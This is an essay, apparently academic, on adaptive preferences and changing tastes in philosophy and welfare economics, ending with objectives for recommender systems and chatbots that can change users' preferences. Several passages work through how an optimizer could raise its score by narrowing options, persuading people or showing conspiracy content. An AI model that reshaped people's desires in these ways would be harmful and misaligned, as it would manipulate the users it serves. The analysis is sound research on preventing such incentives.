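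Nussbaum thinks this condemns far too much. Children who want to fly like birds drop the idea and are probably better off. As a child, she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and many short boys want to be basketball stars. They gave up these desires because they couldn't fulfil them, and they still aren't free to do otherwise, but it wouldn't be kind to revive the desires. In her view, Jayamma's case is different because she stopped wanting fair treatment at work, which people have a right to, whereas nobody has a right to an opera career. We therefore need a theory of justice and of central human goods to say which desires people should keep. Nussbaum supplies a list of central capabilities, which are things that everyone should be able to do or be.

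Nussbaum's account also covers women who never had the desire. Elster's fox wanted the grapes before he gave them up, but a girl who grows up without clean water may never have hoped for it. Nussbaum points out that most of the interesting cases involving women are of this kind.

The philosopher Serene Khader judges preferences by both their content and their history. She treats a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that are bad for flourishing, and would probably be given up in better ones. Khader also warns against assuming that a woman who accepts bad terms has lost the ability to choose. A mother who eats last may want food as much as anyone but be trying to keep the peace with a husband she depends on.

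Donald Bruckner, another philosopher, defends many adaptive preferences as fully rational. He counts such a preference as good if the person, on reflection, is glad to have it. A short man who gave up basketball for chess could meet this test. But Jayamma might have met it too, since the habits that lower a person's hopes can also shape what she thinks of those hopes.

Dorsey, who thought it a tragedy to be content with shuffleboard, denies that adaptation as such matters. He thinks that if we shouldn't rely on a preference, the reason must be something other than its being adaptive. Nussbaum's account is closer to this view than it first appears. The kiln's wages would be unjust whether or not Jayamma had got used to them, and the adaptation explains only why her silence isn't evidence that they are fair. Someone who believes that satisfied preferences are the only good can't say this, because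 he has no other standard for calling the wages bad.

### Disability and disrespect

Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they don't want a cure. Others often discount this as adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that those who do so assume what they need to show. Being content with a condition is suspicious only if we already know that the condition is bad, and people who live with it say it isn't. Nondisabled people have also adapted to their bodies, so if adaptation discredits a deaf woman's lack of interest in hearing, it should also discredit a hearing man's horror at going deaf.

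One could try to settle such cases by giving people more options and seeing what they choose. The women in Andhra Pradesh preferred their new life to the old one. If deaf people who could choose to hear mostly declined, or tried it and went back, that would suggest their contentment isn't sour grapes. But a woman whose friends all use sign language has a lot to lose by changing, and if she did change, she would then adapt to hearing. Clean water is an easier case because we can find out whether dirty water makes people ill without asking their preferences. Barnes's objection is therefore strongest when the only evidence that a condition is bad is that other people would hate to have it.

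Some critics also worry that calling someone's preferences adaptive is disrespectful. Nussbaum reports that critics accuse feminists of brainwashing women who already had their own ideas of what was right. Jaggar, a feminist philosopher, argues that Nussbaum and Susan Okin unwittingly imply that local traditions are the main source of harm to women in poor countries, and that it is Western theorists' job to expose those traditions. This is a fair warning, since someone who concentrates on Jayamma's attitudes may overlook who profits from cheap bricks.

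Nussbaum has two replies to the charge of disrespect. First, her political goal is for women to be able to do certain things, and they remain free not to do them. Second, she denies that deferring to existing preferences is the democratic option, since tradition and intimidation can shape even the desire for liberty. She quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *The Subjection of Women* that men want "not a forced slave but a willing one" and use education to get her. Deferring to preferences formed by that education would give the men what they wanted.

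Adaptation also has serious implications for her own capability approach, as Clark points out in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being*. If officials ask poor people which capabilities matter most, the answers may leave out whatever those people have stopped hoping for, but if officials don't ask, they can again be accused of disrespect.

### Narrowing the options and waiting

An optimizer could use this process just by taking an option away and waiting for people to stop wanting it, without lying to them or tampering with their brains.

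Suppose a system runs a region's budget, and 1,000 villagers want a Saturday bus to the football matches in the next town. The same money would satisfy 300 equally strong desires elsewhere every year. If each satisfied desire counts for 1 a year, the bus wins by 1,000 to 300. But suppose that after the system cancels the bus, half of those who still want to go lose interest each year, and come to want a quiet Saturday at home just as much. The number of frustrated villagers is then 1,000 in the first year, 500 in the second and 250 in the third. After seven years, the losses add up to 1,984 and the gains elsewhere to 2,100, so canceling the bus gives the higher total. If N people want something, a fraction f of the remainder give up each year, and the savings satisfy g other desires a year, the cut pays off after roughly

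N / (f × g)

years, which here is 1,000 / (0.5 × 300), or 6.7. If only a tenth gave up each year, it would take 33 years.

Nobody knows the real rates, and people sometimes want a thing more once someone has taken it away. The result also depends on which desires the score counts. If the villagers lose interest in football without coming to want anything else, the cut never produces a net gain when only satisfied desires count, but it still produces one after seven years when only frustrated desires count, as antifrustrationists recommend.

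A system that looks only one year ahead would never cancel the bus to save money. But suppose a fuel shortage stops the bus for two years. By the third year, only 250 villagers still want to go, so the system spends the money on the 300 other desires instead. The bus never comes back, although nobody planned to change what the villagers want.

This route is also cheaper than the direct alterations considered earlier, which took 4 units a person, because canceling a bus saves money. A wish not to be altered gives the villagers little protection, since few people would see a new bus timetable as interference with their minds.

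Elster's test would flag the villagers' case, because they want to stay at home and aren't free to go to the match. It would also flag the case of their children, who never wanted to go and so don't fit his definition. But it would flag everything else the region can't afford too, and the system could technically pass it by running one bus at four in the morning. Nussbaum and Khader would probably not mind the loss of one pastime among many, but they would object at once if the system let the wells go bad, whether or not anybody complained. Their accounts therefore protect people's basic goods and leave the system free to shrink most other desires. Bruckner would ask the villagers, who after ten years might well say they are glad to spend Saturdays at home.

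Dorsey's view of self-interest suggested another rule, that the system should serve only the desires people would have whatever it did. This rule doesn't save the bus. The system gets no credit for the new love of quiet Saturdays, but it can also ignore every villager who would have gone on wanting football only if the bus had kept running. In the third year, that leaves 250 desires in favor of keeping the bus, just as before, and the benefits of the cut again outweigh the losses after seven years.

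Hibbard's approach does better because it scores the future by the preferences people have now. Today 1,000 villagers want the bus to run this year, next year and the year after, so the system would gain nothing by cancelling it and waiting for them to stop caring. But if engineers switched the system on after the fuel shortage, it would start from the preferences of people who had already stopped caring. Likewise, at Jayamma's kiln, it would have found no demand for equal pay.

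## Past, present and future desires of the same person

The villagers wanted their Saturday bus before the system canceled it, and ten years later they were glad to stay at home. They were sincere both times, so an objective based on their preferences needs a rule for which ones count. Everybody faces a version of this problem. Bricker (1980) points out in *Prudence* that our values change as we do, and that a person's idea of a good life at one time may conflict radically with her idea of it at another.

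### Hare's scheme

R. M. Hare sorted preferences by when a person has them and which time they are about. *Logic, Fact and Representation*, a study of Hare's moral philosophy, illustrates this with a smoker. He wants a cigarette now, which is a now-for-now preference. In an hour he will want another, and that will be a then-for-then preference, because he will have it at that later time and it will be about that time. But he would also like, now, to have the willpower to refuse the second cigarette, which is a now-for-then preference.

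Hare's requirement of prudence is that we should want, above all, to maximize the satisfaction of our now-for-now preferences (what we want now for the present) and our then-for-then preferences (what we will want at a later time for that time). A now-for-then preference, which is a present preference about the future, must give way if it conflicts with what the person will want when the time comes. A smoker's present wish for willpower in the future therefore gives way to his future craving, unless he will also have other preferences later, such as wanting to breathe easily at sixty, that outweigh the craving.

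This often gives sensible advice. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park at age ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love such a trip now but probably won't at ninety, so he should keep his money.

Hare called the requirement a simplifying assumption. It let him avoid the question, raised by the philosopher Richard Brandt, of whether a sadistic wish that lasts an angry hour should count only 1/720 as much as one that lasts a month. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, notes that the requirement can easily look ad hoc. The philosopher Ingmar Persson objected that a later preference may rest on worse information than the present one. A man who expects to be drunk and want to drive home at midnight would be foolish to leave himself the car keys.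 Hare could exclude the drunken preference as irrational, but he would then need a standard for which changes of mind are rational.

A machine that followed Hare's requirement would have an incentive to change what people want, because it could influence the then-for-then preferences it counted. Suppose a father wants to keep caring about his children. If the machine could make him indifferent to them within ten years, and content with being indifferent, his present wish would not count against doing so.

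### Acting on one's present values

The opposite rule counts only what a person wants now. The philosopher Thomas Nagel describes a young man who values spontaneity, sex and frequent risks, and who expects to care about security, wealth and status in twenty years. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, uses this case against the view that we should give our future desires the same weight as our present ones. On that view, the young man shouldn't sign petitions that might embarrass his respectable middle-aged self, unless an impartial calculation allows it. Equal weighting may be reasonable if he regards his values as mere tastes. But if he believes that his present values are justified and his later ones will be contemptible, Parfit thinks it is clearly irrational to weigh them equally.

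The young man might expect to grow wiser with age. Parfit replies that if the man already believes a particular later view will be better justified than his present one, he has in effect changed his mind, so he can still act on what he now believes. People also do not always grow wiser; Parfit remarks that many poets make worse choices with each new edition of their *Selected Poems*.

Parfit's reply works for the young man himself but not for an outsider. A machine might correctly predict that a teenager's views will improve, even though she now rejects the views she will come to hold. To act on those later views, it would have to judge that they are better. It couldn't rely on her later approval as evidence, because she might also approve of her views if they had changed for the worse.

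The hardest case for counting only present desires is a boy who starts smoking, knowing but hardly caring that it may make him suffer greatly in fifty years. Parfit thinks such imprudence is seriously wrong, even if we can't always call it irrational. He compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote and can't defend themselves against us. This gives the boy a reason to stop even if he doesn't care now about his future suffering.

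### The Russian nobleman

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he asks her himself. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

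If you promise a friend never to give him cigarettes, you can ignore him when he begs for one, because addiction impairs his judgment. But the Russian is of sound mind, and we normally think that such a person can release others from promises they made to him. Parfit suggests that the wife may feel unable to accept her husband's release because she made the promise to someone else, his earlier self. On Parfit's view, a person's survival over time consists in connections of memory, intention and character (along with bodily continuity). These connections can be stronger or weaker, like those between medieval England and England today.

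In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objects that this reasoning also undermines the young man's plan. Parfit holds that one person's promise cannot bind another. If the middle-aged husband is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away the husband's inheritance. The wife has probably changed over twenty years too, so she may no longer be the self who made the promise. She may not even be the middle-aged man's wife, since marriage vows end at death and the man she married has, in this sense, died.

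Many readers side with the young man partly because they like his ideals. Suppose he had instead been a reactionary who feared growing soft, and had made his wife promise never to let him give land to the peasants. Few of us would want her to hold him to that if he grew generous. In both cases a young man binds his older self, so the timing of his desires can't explain why we judge the cases differently. In Parfit's 1973 version, the Russian asks his wife to regard the older man as his "later self". In the 1984 version, which Beck quotes, the phrase is "corrupted later self", which adds a judgment about which ideals are better.

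Like his wife, a machine that counted only the young socialist's present desires would side with him, but it might go further. It would have a reason to keep him away from books and friends that might change his mind, because a man who remained a socialist would never try to keep the land. Doing so would lock in the preferences he had at one moment.

He would have some protection if he also now wanted to hear the other side. Pettigrew describes Giang, who takes everything seriously but would like to value frivolity a little more. A machine that served Giang's present desires would help him change. Such a machine would do much less for people whose views would change in ways they haven't yet imagined, since they can hardly want those changes in advance.

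### Desires a person no longer has

One could avoid favoring any moment by giving equal weight to all the desires a person has during her life. This would protect the boy's older self from his smoking without letting older selves always overrule younger ones. Parfit tests the idea on a man whose two strongest desires, for fifty years, are that Venice be saved and that he help save it. He pays regularly into a fund for the city. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice.

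Suppose each of the old desires had strength 8, the new one has strength 10, and the man has five years left to live. If we multiply strength by years, the old desires count for 800 and the new one for 50. By this measure, he should apparently keep paying to save Venice, even though he no longer wants to and never will again.

We can ignore some past desires without difficulty. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if she still feels like it then. Parfit calls such desires conditional on their own persistence. But the man wanted Venice to be saved whether or not he went on caring about it.

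We might also ignore desires that a person gave up because he changed his mind about what is worth wanting. Parfit finds this plausible, but points out that Nagel's young man could then ignore the future desires that he will acquire by changing his mind. This rule also doesn't cover desires that fade, as when a would-be poet takes up another career without thinking any less of poetry.

The problem is worse for preference utilitarians, who must weigh one person's past desires against other people's present ones. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed selling the house but now mildly favors it. If only the strength of her preferences matters, Tom should keep the house. By the same reasoning, a world in which everyone has died could be better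 than one full of satisfied people, because it contains things the dead wanted very strongly.

Rønnow-Rasmussen considers counting only the pleasure people feel when they get what they want. This would exclude past desires, but it would also exclude a father's present wish for his daughters to be happy if he never learns that they are. Giving past desires less weight would avoid both results, but he finds no justification for this within preference utilitarianism. He concludes that the theory has a serious problem.

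Counting past desires would also give an advantage to anyone who could influence people early in their lives. A sect might persuade children to want, sincerely and unconditionally, to remain members until they died. If some of them left at forty, the sect could cite their decades of intense devotion against a few years of doubt. An optimizer that counted their earlier desires would have a reason to return them to the sect, even if they had firmly abandoned its beliefs.

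### Choices that create the person who judges them

Some choices create the desires a person will later use to judge them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what someone values. Pettigrew struggled for more than a decade with whether to adopt a child. He valued his time with friends, but had seen some of them become parents and come to value time with their children more. If he adopted, the same might happen to him, and he might then be glad he had done it.

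Expecting to be glad of a choice afterward can be a poor reason to make it. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would avoid that risk. But if she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child so much that she will prefer having had this child to any other. Her later preference may be sincere, well informed and lifelong, yet it hardly seems to justify conceiving now.

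The same difficulty affects nudges, which steer people's choices without taking options away. One test of a nudge is whether the person later judges it legitimate. In a paper on nudging, Pettigrew considers an objection from Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that if the nudge led to a transformative experience, the person may approve of it only because it changed her values.

Sometimes a person's later self will disapprove of whatever she chooses. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, discusses someone who knows that she will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she doesn't. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), he represents a dilemma of this type with numbers, positive for a life the person likes and negative for one she dislikes.

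| | Attitude to being unmarried | Attitude to being married |
|---|---|---|
| If she stays unmarried | −2 | 0 |
| If she marries | 8 | 6 |

In each row, she gives the higher number to the life she isn't leading. Bykvist compares only her attitude to unmarried life when she is unmarried (−2) with her attitude to married life when she is married (6). By this rule, married life is better for her. The 8 doesn't matter, because it is her attitude to unmarried life when she is married. The rule has the advantage of giving the same answer whichever life she chooses.

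It can also overrule a preference that she would have in both lives. Suppose the top row were 0 and −2 instead. She would then prefer being unmarried whether or not she married, but she would like married life and only be indifferent to unmarried life. Bykvist accepts that married life would still be better for her, because he thinks a life she likes must be better for her than one she is indifferent to. People who give more weight to her preferences will find this harder to accept.

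Bykvist assumes that a person's attitudes stay constant within each possible life. He leaves conflicts between attitudes held at different times, and the creation of new desires, for a fuller theory. On its own, his rule would reward an optimizer for changing what people want, as Heathwood's measure of well-being does.

### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a kind of collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The person should choose by a weighted average of those values. Since no self has sole authority, the young socialist could give some weight to his older self's values without giving up his ideals altogether.

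In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can become either a police officer or a conservation officer. The conservation job suits her present values better, but police training would probably make her value conformity more. She would then fit police work slightly better than she now fits conservation work. Suppose she rates conservation at 7 and police work at 3, and that her rating of conservation would stay at 7 if she chose it. If she joined the police, she would come to rate police work at 8. Leaving out her past selves, and giving her present self weight p and her future self weight 1 − p, the two options score

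- conservation: 7p + 7(1 − p) = 7
- police: 3p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 5p

so she should join the police only if p is below 0.2.

The answer depends on the weights, and Pettigrew devotes the second half of the book to how to set them. Aneri's own preferences may not determine the right weights, because if she becomes a police officer and comes to love the work, she might want to give her earlier doubts less weight than she would give them today. The average also requires a common scale for her different selves, much as Harsanyi needed one for different people.

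Averaging limits reshaping but doesn't rule it out. If p is 0.5, police work scores 5.5, but it would score 7.5 and beat conservation if training could make Aneri rate it at 12. Capping every self's ratings at 10 would prevent this, since police work could then score at most 6.5. With the cap, no training could make police work the better choice as long as p was at least 3/7. The protection depends on both the cap and the weight p, and whoever controlled them could remove it.

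One natural way to set the weights is to follow Parfit's idea that we may reasonably care less about later selves to whom we are less psychologically connected. A self produced by drastic brain surgery would then count for little. But a system that decided afresh each day would always compare today's person with tomorrow's, and those two are closely connected. It could therefore change a person a great deal over several years without ever taking a step that the weights discouraged.

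### Why neutrality between times is not enough

If we give every year of a person's life the same weight, we can add up her desires once we know what they are. But her choice of whether to become a parent partly determines what she will desire.

Consider a woman of thirty who may adopt a child and expects to live to seventy. For the last ten years, she has rated a life centered on friends at 7 and a life as a parent at 4. If she doesn't adopt, her ratings will stay the same. If she does, she will rate the life centered on friends at 3 and the life as a parent at 9 for the remaining forty years. Here are the totals for the fifty years from age twenty to seventy.

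| | Life with friends | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| By the desires she has if she doesn't adopt | 350 | 200 |
| By the desires she has if she adopts | 190 | 400 |

Both rows give every year equal weight, but life with friends ranks higher in the first and life as a parent ranks higher in the second, so neutrality between times isn't enough to decide which row to use.

We could judge each life by the desires she would have in it, compare 350 with 400, and advise her to adopt. But this is a further rule, similar to Bykvist's, and it creates the same incentive to reshape her desires. We could instead decline to compare the rows and say that either choice is acceptable. That may be good advice for the woman, who can then decide for herself. But a machine choosing for her could pick whichever life suits its other goals and still cite a calculation that treats every year of her life equally.

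## Judging a policy by preferences that the policy changes

When economists evaluate a policy that changes what people want, they face much the same problem as the woman deciding whether to adopt. Suppose a town council could close its ten central streets to cars, or license a district of late-night bars. An economist would normally ask how much residents would pay for each project, or how much they would need to be paid to put up with it. But the answers may change once people have lived with the project for a few years. Here is what each project is worth to a typical resident, in dollars a month.

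| | By tastes before the project | By tastes after it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the streets | −10 | 30 |
| Licensing the bars | 8 | −5 |

Residents oppose closing the streets, but would later pay to keep them closed. They want the bars now, but living near bars would give them a taste for quiet evenings. If they had only underestimated the noise, their tastes would not have changed. A council that went by present tastes would license the bars and leave the streets open, while one that went by later tastes would do the opposite.

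Most welfare economics avoids the problem by assuming that tastes are fixed. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) explains that economists have long kept this assumption because they want to judge policies by what individuals want, without deciding for them which goods are worth having. On this view, a person's choice should count whatever caused it, just as a ballot counts whatever led the voter to cast it. But if a policy changes people's preferences, the standard used to judge the policy depends on the policy itself.

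Harsanyi addressed this problem early, in *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (1953). His later method, which uses empathy to compare different people, could also compare the same resident before and after the streets close, though again no observation could directly test the comparison.

### Tastes that only seem to change

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that economists can explain behavior without assuming that tastes change. In their model, people want basic things such as prestige or the enjoyment of music, and use goods, time and skill to produce them. Someone who often hears good music gets better at appreciating it, so she enjoys each hour of listening more. She may then listen more, though her tastes haven't changed. Heroin has the opposite effect. Each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce, so a user may take increasing amounts even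 as the euphoria declines.

They treat advertising the same way. Suppose a $60 pair of shoes gives its owner one unit of prestige, and an advertising campaign raises that to two. The price of a unit of prestige has fallen from $60 to $30, so people may buy more shoes without any change in how much they value prestige.

If Stigler and Becker are right, the council needs only to find the residents' underlying tastes, which give a fixed ranking of the two projects. But they admit that nobody can prove the hypothesis directly, and defend it by how much behavior it explains. One can redescribe almost any change of taste as a change in skill or price. The redescription also gives little protection against manipulation, because buyers in the model only have to believe, correctly or not, that the shoes bring more prestige. An optimizer that measured welfare with this model could treat successfully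 deceiving buyers as equivalent to lowering a price.

### Improvement by small steps

Von Weizsäcker accepts that tastes change and asks when we can still speak of progress. He assumes that people value their actual situation more highly than they would if they were in a different one. On this assumption, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. He calls such preferences adaptive, or, more clearly, calls the assumption preference conservatism. His use of "adaptive" is broader than that of Elster and Sen, who were concerned with people getting used to deprivation.

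The street closures fit this pattern. Suppose each closed street is worth $1 a month to a resident, but changing d streets at once from what she is used to also causes her d²/5 dollars of annoyance. Closing all ten is then worth 10 − 20 = −10. Once she is used to the closures, reopening the streets would take away the $10 benefit and cause $20 of annoyance, which gives the 30 in the table.

The council could instead close one street at a time and wait for people to adjust. Each closure would then be worth 1 − 0.2 = $0.80, so residents would approve every one. They would never approve reopening a street, since that would cost them $1.20. By von Weizsäcker's standard, the closed streets are better because the town can get there from open streets by steps that residents approve, but can't return that way.

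This gives a consistent ranking only if such steps never lead back to where they started. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, proved that if they never do, then under certain conditions a single ranking places bundle of goods A above bundle B exactly when the person could get from B to A by improvements. One condition is that what people end up buying at given prices doesn't depend on the tastes they started with.

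In the later paper, he showed that preference conservatism rules out circles if three other assumptions hold. Tiny changes in goods or tastes must not reverse a strict preference, more of everything must always be better, and a technical condition must limit how indifference curves for different tastes can cross. Without such assumptions, even someone with conservative preferences can go in circles. Suppose she ranks three options, from best to worst, as B, A, C when she is used to A; C, B, A when she is used to B; and A, C, B when she is used to C. She will willingly move from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A.

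The preferences of people who tire of whatever they have can also cycle. The residents would welcome the bars, then welcome their closure, and might well want them back after some quiet years. An optimizer rewarded for each change that residents welcome could open and close the bars indefinitely.

The ranking also rests on what von Weizsäcker calls the improvement axiom, that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even though they know their tastes will change along the way. He considers this a weak assumption, and for most purchases it probably is. But Parfit's young Russian socialist would reject it, because he might welcome a little more comfort every year and end up as the landowner he was afraid of becoming.

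The economist Robert Pollak, who modeled habit formation in the 1970s, made a related objection. He argued that even when a single utility function describes what people buy once they have fully adapted, it doesn't necessarily measure their welfare.

Von Weizsäcker's main theorems are about tastes that depend only on a person's own past consumption. A powerful planner could choose the order of the steps and also persuade people to welcome each one. Von Weizsäcker is not much worried by the mild form of this. He thinks one advantage of markets is that entrepreneurs can launch products that most people would have rejected beforehand but approve of afterward.

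### Advertising

Economists' most concrete arguments about changing tastes concern advertising. In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) judged advertising first by people's tastes before they saw it and then by their tastes afterward.

Suppose a company is the only seller of a running shoe that costs $20 a pair to make. Without advertising, it sells 100 pairs at $60. A $600 campaign raises the price at which the company can sell any given number of pairs by $8, and it then sells 110 pairs at $64. Its profit before paying for the campaign rises from $4,000 to $4,840, so it gains $240 after paying the $600.

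But $400 of the increase comes from people who would have bought the first 100 pairs anyway and now pay $4 more. That money only moves from buyers to the seller. Society gains ten more pairs of shoes, worth an average of $58 each by the old tastes and $66 by the new ones. Each pair costs $20 to make, so the net gain is $380 by the old tastes and $460 by the new ones. Both are less than the $600 spent on the campaign, so the campaign is wasteful whichever tastes we use.

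Dixit and Norman's general result covers small increases in advertising that also raise the price. Such an increase can benefit society only if it is profitable, but not every profitable increase does. They concluded that the market supplies too much advertising of this kind, even judged by the tastes the advertising produces.

Critics questioned several steps in the calculation. Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, a survey of the field, finds mixed evidence that advertising raises prices. An advertisement that only tells new customers that a product exists may leave its price unchanged. Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, pointed out that the calculation fails with more than one consumer, because it assumes that the shoes sold before the campaign already went to the people who would want them most after it. If the campaign makes a marathon runner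 want a pair more than somebody who already has one does, the calculation leaves out the gain from getting the shoes to the runner.

In another comment on the article, Fisher and McGowan (1979) objected that Dixit and Norman had ignored the benefit consumers get from advertising itself. In the example, the campaign makes each of the first 100 pairs worth $8 more to its buyer. If we count that $800, the $140 loss measured by the new tastes becomes a $660 gain.

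Whether we should count it depends on whether people who will pay more for the shoes also get more out of them. Perhaps they do, if their friends have seen the advertisements and are impressed. *Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Alston, Chalfant and Piggott, 1997) quotes a reply by Dixit and Norman, who said the real issue is whether people have preferences about advertising itself or it merely shifts their preferences over goods. Dixit and Norman suspected that some people would choose the first answer because they disliked the consequences of the second.

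Counting the $800 also means comparing a person's satisfaction under her old tastes with her satisfaction under her new ones, whereas Dixit and Norman judge both situations by the same tastes. This approach is close to the proactive view, which holds that people benefit from acquiring new desires that are then satisfied. An optimizer could raise satisfaction measured this way without making any shoes, just by getting people to care more about the shoes they own.

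Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, took the first answer. They assumed that tastes stay the same, treated advertisements as complements to the product, and found that there can be too much advertising or too little. Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, accepts their test that people will pay for an advertisement that is good for them but have to be paid or forced to watch a bad one. He concludes that most of what we think of as advertising is bad by this test. He adds that advertisements can sell a product just as well by making people unhappy with what they already have.

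### Equivalent income

The economist Marc Fleurbaey has a more careful way to compare people with different tastes. He fixes a reference level for something other than income, such as good health. A person's equivalent income is the income that, together with good health, she would consider just as good as her actual income and health. The method doesn't require measuring how strongly she feels about anything.

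Suppose a woman has $3,000 a month and a bad knee, and would give up $1,000 a month for a healthy one. Her equivalent income is $2,000. If a planner persuades her that she never much liked walking, she might give up only $100, and her equivalent income rises to $2,900 though her knee is no better. Curing the knee would raise it to $3,000 whatever her tastes. The planner therefore can't inflate the figure for people who are already healthy, but persuading those who aren't could raise it almost as much as an operation would, for much less money.

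With a different reference level, the planner would gain from a different kind of influence. If the reference were a bad knee, the planner could raise the figure by making healthy people dread injury, since they would then need a higher income to make up for a bad knee. Someone has to choose the reference level, and the woman's own preferences don't determine which is right.

### Preferences that people choose

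People sometimes try to change their own outlook. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model a person who adopts a worldview partly for the life it will lead to. Suppose an ambitious lawyer rates a demanding job at 6. If she learned to value contentment, she would take a quiet job that she would then rate at 9, although she rates it at only 2 today. Bernheim and colleagues give her present worldview a weight λ and the new one 1 − λ, so changing is worth

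9(1 − λ) + 2λ = 9 − 7λ

and she changes if λ is below 3/7. They call her willingness to give weight to the new worldview mindset flexibility.

This theory resembles Pettigrew's average of present and future selves, but it describes how people behave rather than how they should behave. A planner who used it as an objective would have a reason to make people more flexible, because their present views get no weight when λ is 0.

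People's feelings about choosing raise a further problem for economists who infer welfare from choices. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) consider decisions that cause guilt, pride or anxiety. Someone may give money away mainly because she would feel guilty about refusing, so her choice doesn't show whether she would be better off if somebody else had decided. They describe each option by the sensations it produces, and combine data on choices with people's reports of their well-being. This is a reasonable way to study guilt, but a planner that could produce the sensations directly would have the same opportunities as one that maximizes felt satisfaction.

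### Counting only what all choices agree on

Dixit and Norman did not have to choose between old and new tastes, because they reached the same conclusion with either. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) base a general method on this kind of agreement. They compare a person's choices across situations that may differ in when she chooses, how the options are presented, or which option is the default. Roughly, she is better off with x than with y if she never chooses y when x is available. They show that this ranking has no cycles, and that no other criterion can rank more pairs of options without sometimes overruling her choices.

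The method requires distinguishing features of the options from features of the choice. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if a planner chose for the person. A red car is still red when a planner picks it, so its color is a feature of the option. The time at which the person decides is a feature of the choice, so if she prefers one option on Monday and another on Tuesday, the method gives neither preference priority.

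The method therefore can't rank either project, since residents would choose differently before and after each one. But if the council closed the streets and paid each resident $11 a month, the package would be worth $1 by the old tastes and $41 by the new ones, so the method would recommend it.

As long as people's earlier choices still count, a planner can't get a project approved under this method just by changing their tastes, but it can remove an objection to the project. Suppose a man would refuse brain surgery that left him wanting only to lie on the ground, unless he had first been through a month of skilled persuasion. Because of that one exception, the method no longer ranks refusing above the surgery. A planner that must avoid only what is unambiguously worse can now operate on him. A planner that may do only what is unambiguously better still can't, but this stricter rule, which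 resembles a proposal that every reward function a machine could bring about must agree, would also give no guidance on many ordinary policies, such as teaching children to love music.

Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to leave out situations that confuse or manipulate the person. Leaving out the month of persuasion would restore the ranking against the surgery. But they acknowledge that choices alone can't always show which situations to leave out. For example, some people trust a decision made in advance because it is free of temptation, while others trust one made at the time because the person fully appreciates the reward only then.

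*Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* proposes using second-order preferences to refine rankings like Bernheim and Rangel's by asking which preferences people identify with. This could help in the case of a smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke, but it would help much less if the planner could also change second-order preferences.

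## Machine objectives for people whose preferences can change

Unlike a council that makes a single decision to close its streets, a video site or chatbot acts on the same person thousands of times, and each action can change how she judges the next one. Carroll and colleagues extended the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover such systems and compared eight objectives that engineers might give them.

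The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state and the system takes an action. The state and action together determine how likely each next state is, and a reward function assigns points to the step. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most points on average over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

In that model the reward function never changes. The dynamic-reward version adds the person's evaluative state, or outlook, written θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she rates things. Each outlook has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change both her outlook and the world. A person with one outlook can also rate steps at which she has a different one, as when a sober man says what his friends should do with his car keys once he is drunk.

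An engineer could treat the outlook as part of the state and use the standard model. Carroll and colleagues prove that this always works once someone has decided how to score a whole history of states, actions and outlooks. Choosing how to score it is the hard part, because the outlooks in the history may imply different scores for the same step.

### Influence and the inaction baseline

To say that a system has changed someone, we need to know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, which always does nothing, and compare other policies with it. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the outlooks she goes through:

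P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

An objective has an influence incentive if every policy that maximizes it changes people's preferences. This includes changes that are side effects, so an objective that only rewarded acting at random would have an influence incentive if random behavior happened to change people's preferences.

It is often unclear what counts as doing nothing, since a news feed has to put something at the top. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as the default, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for a teaching system may be a human tutor. A feed that has always shown outrage would count as having no influence if its designers took outrage as the default.

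### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or leave him alone, which returns him to his original outlook. Here is how he rates each action.

| | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original outlook | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

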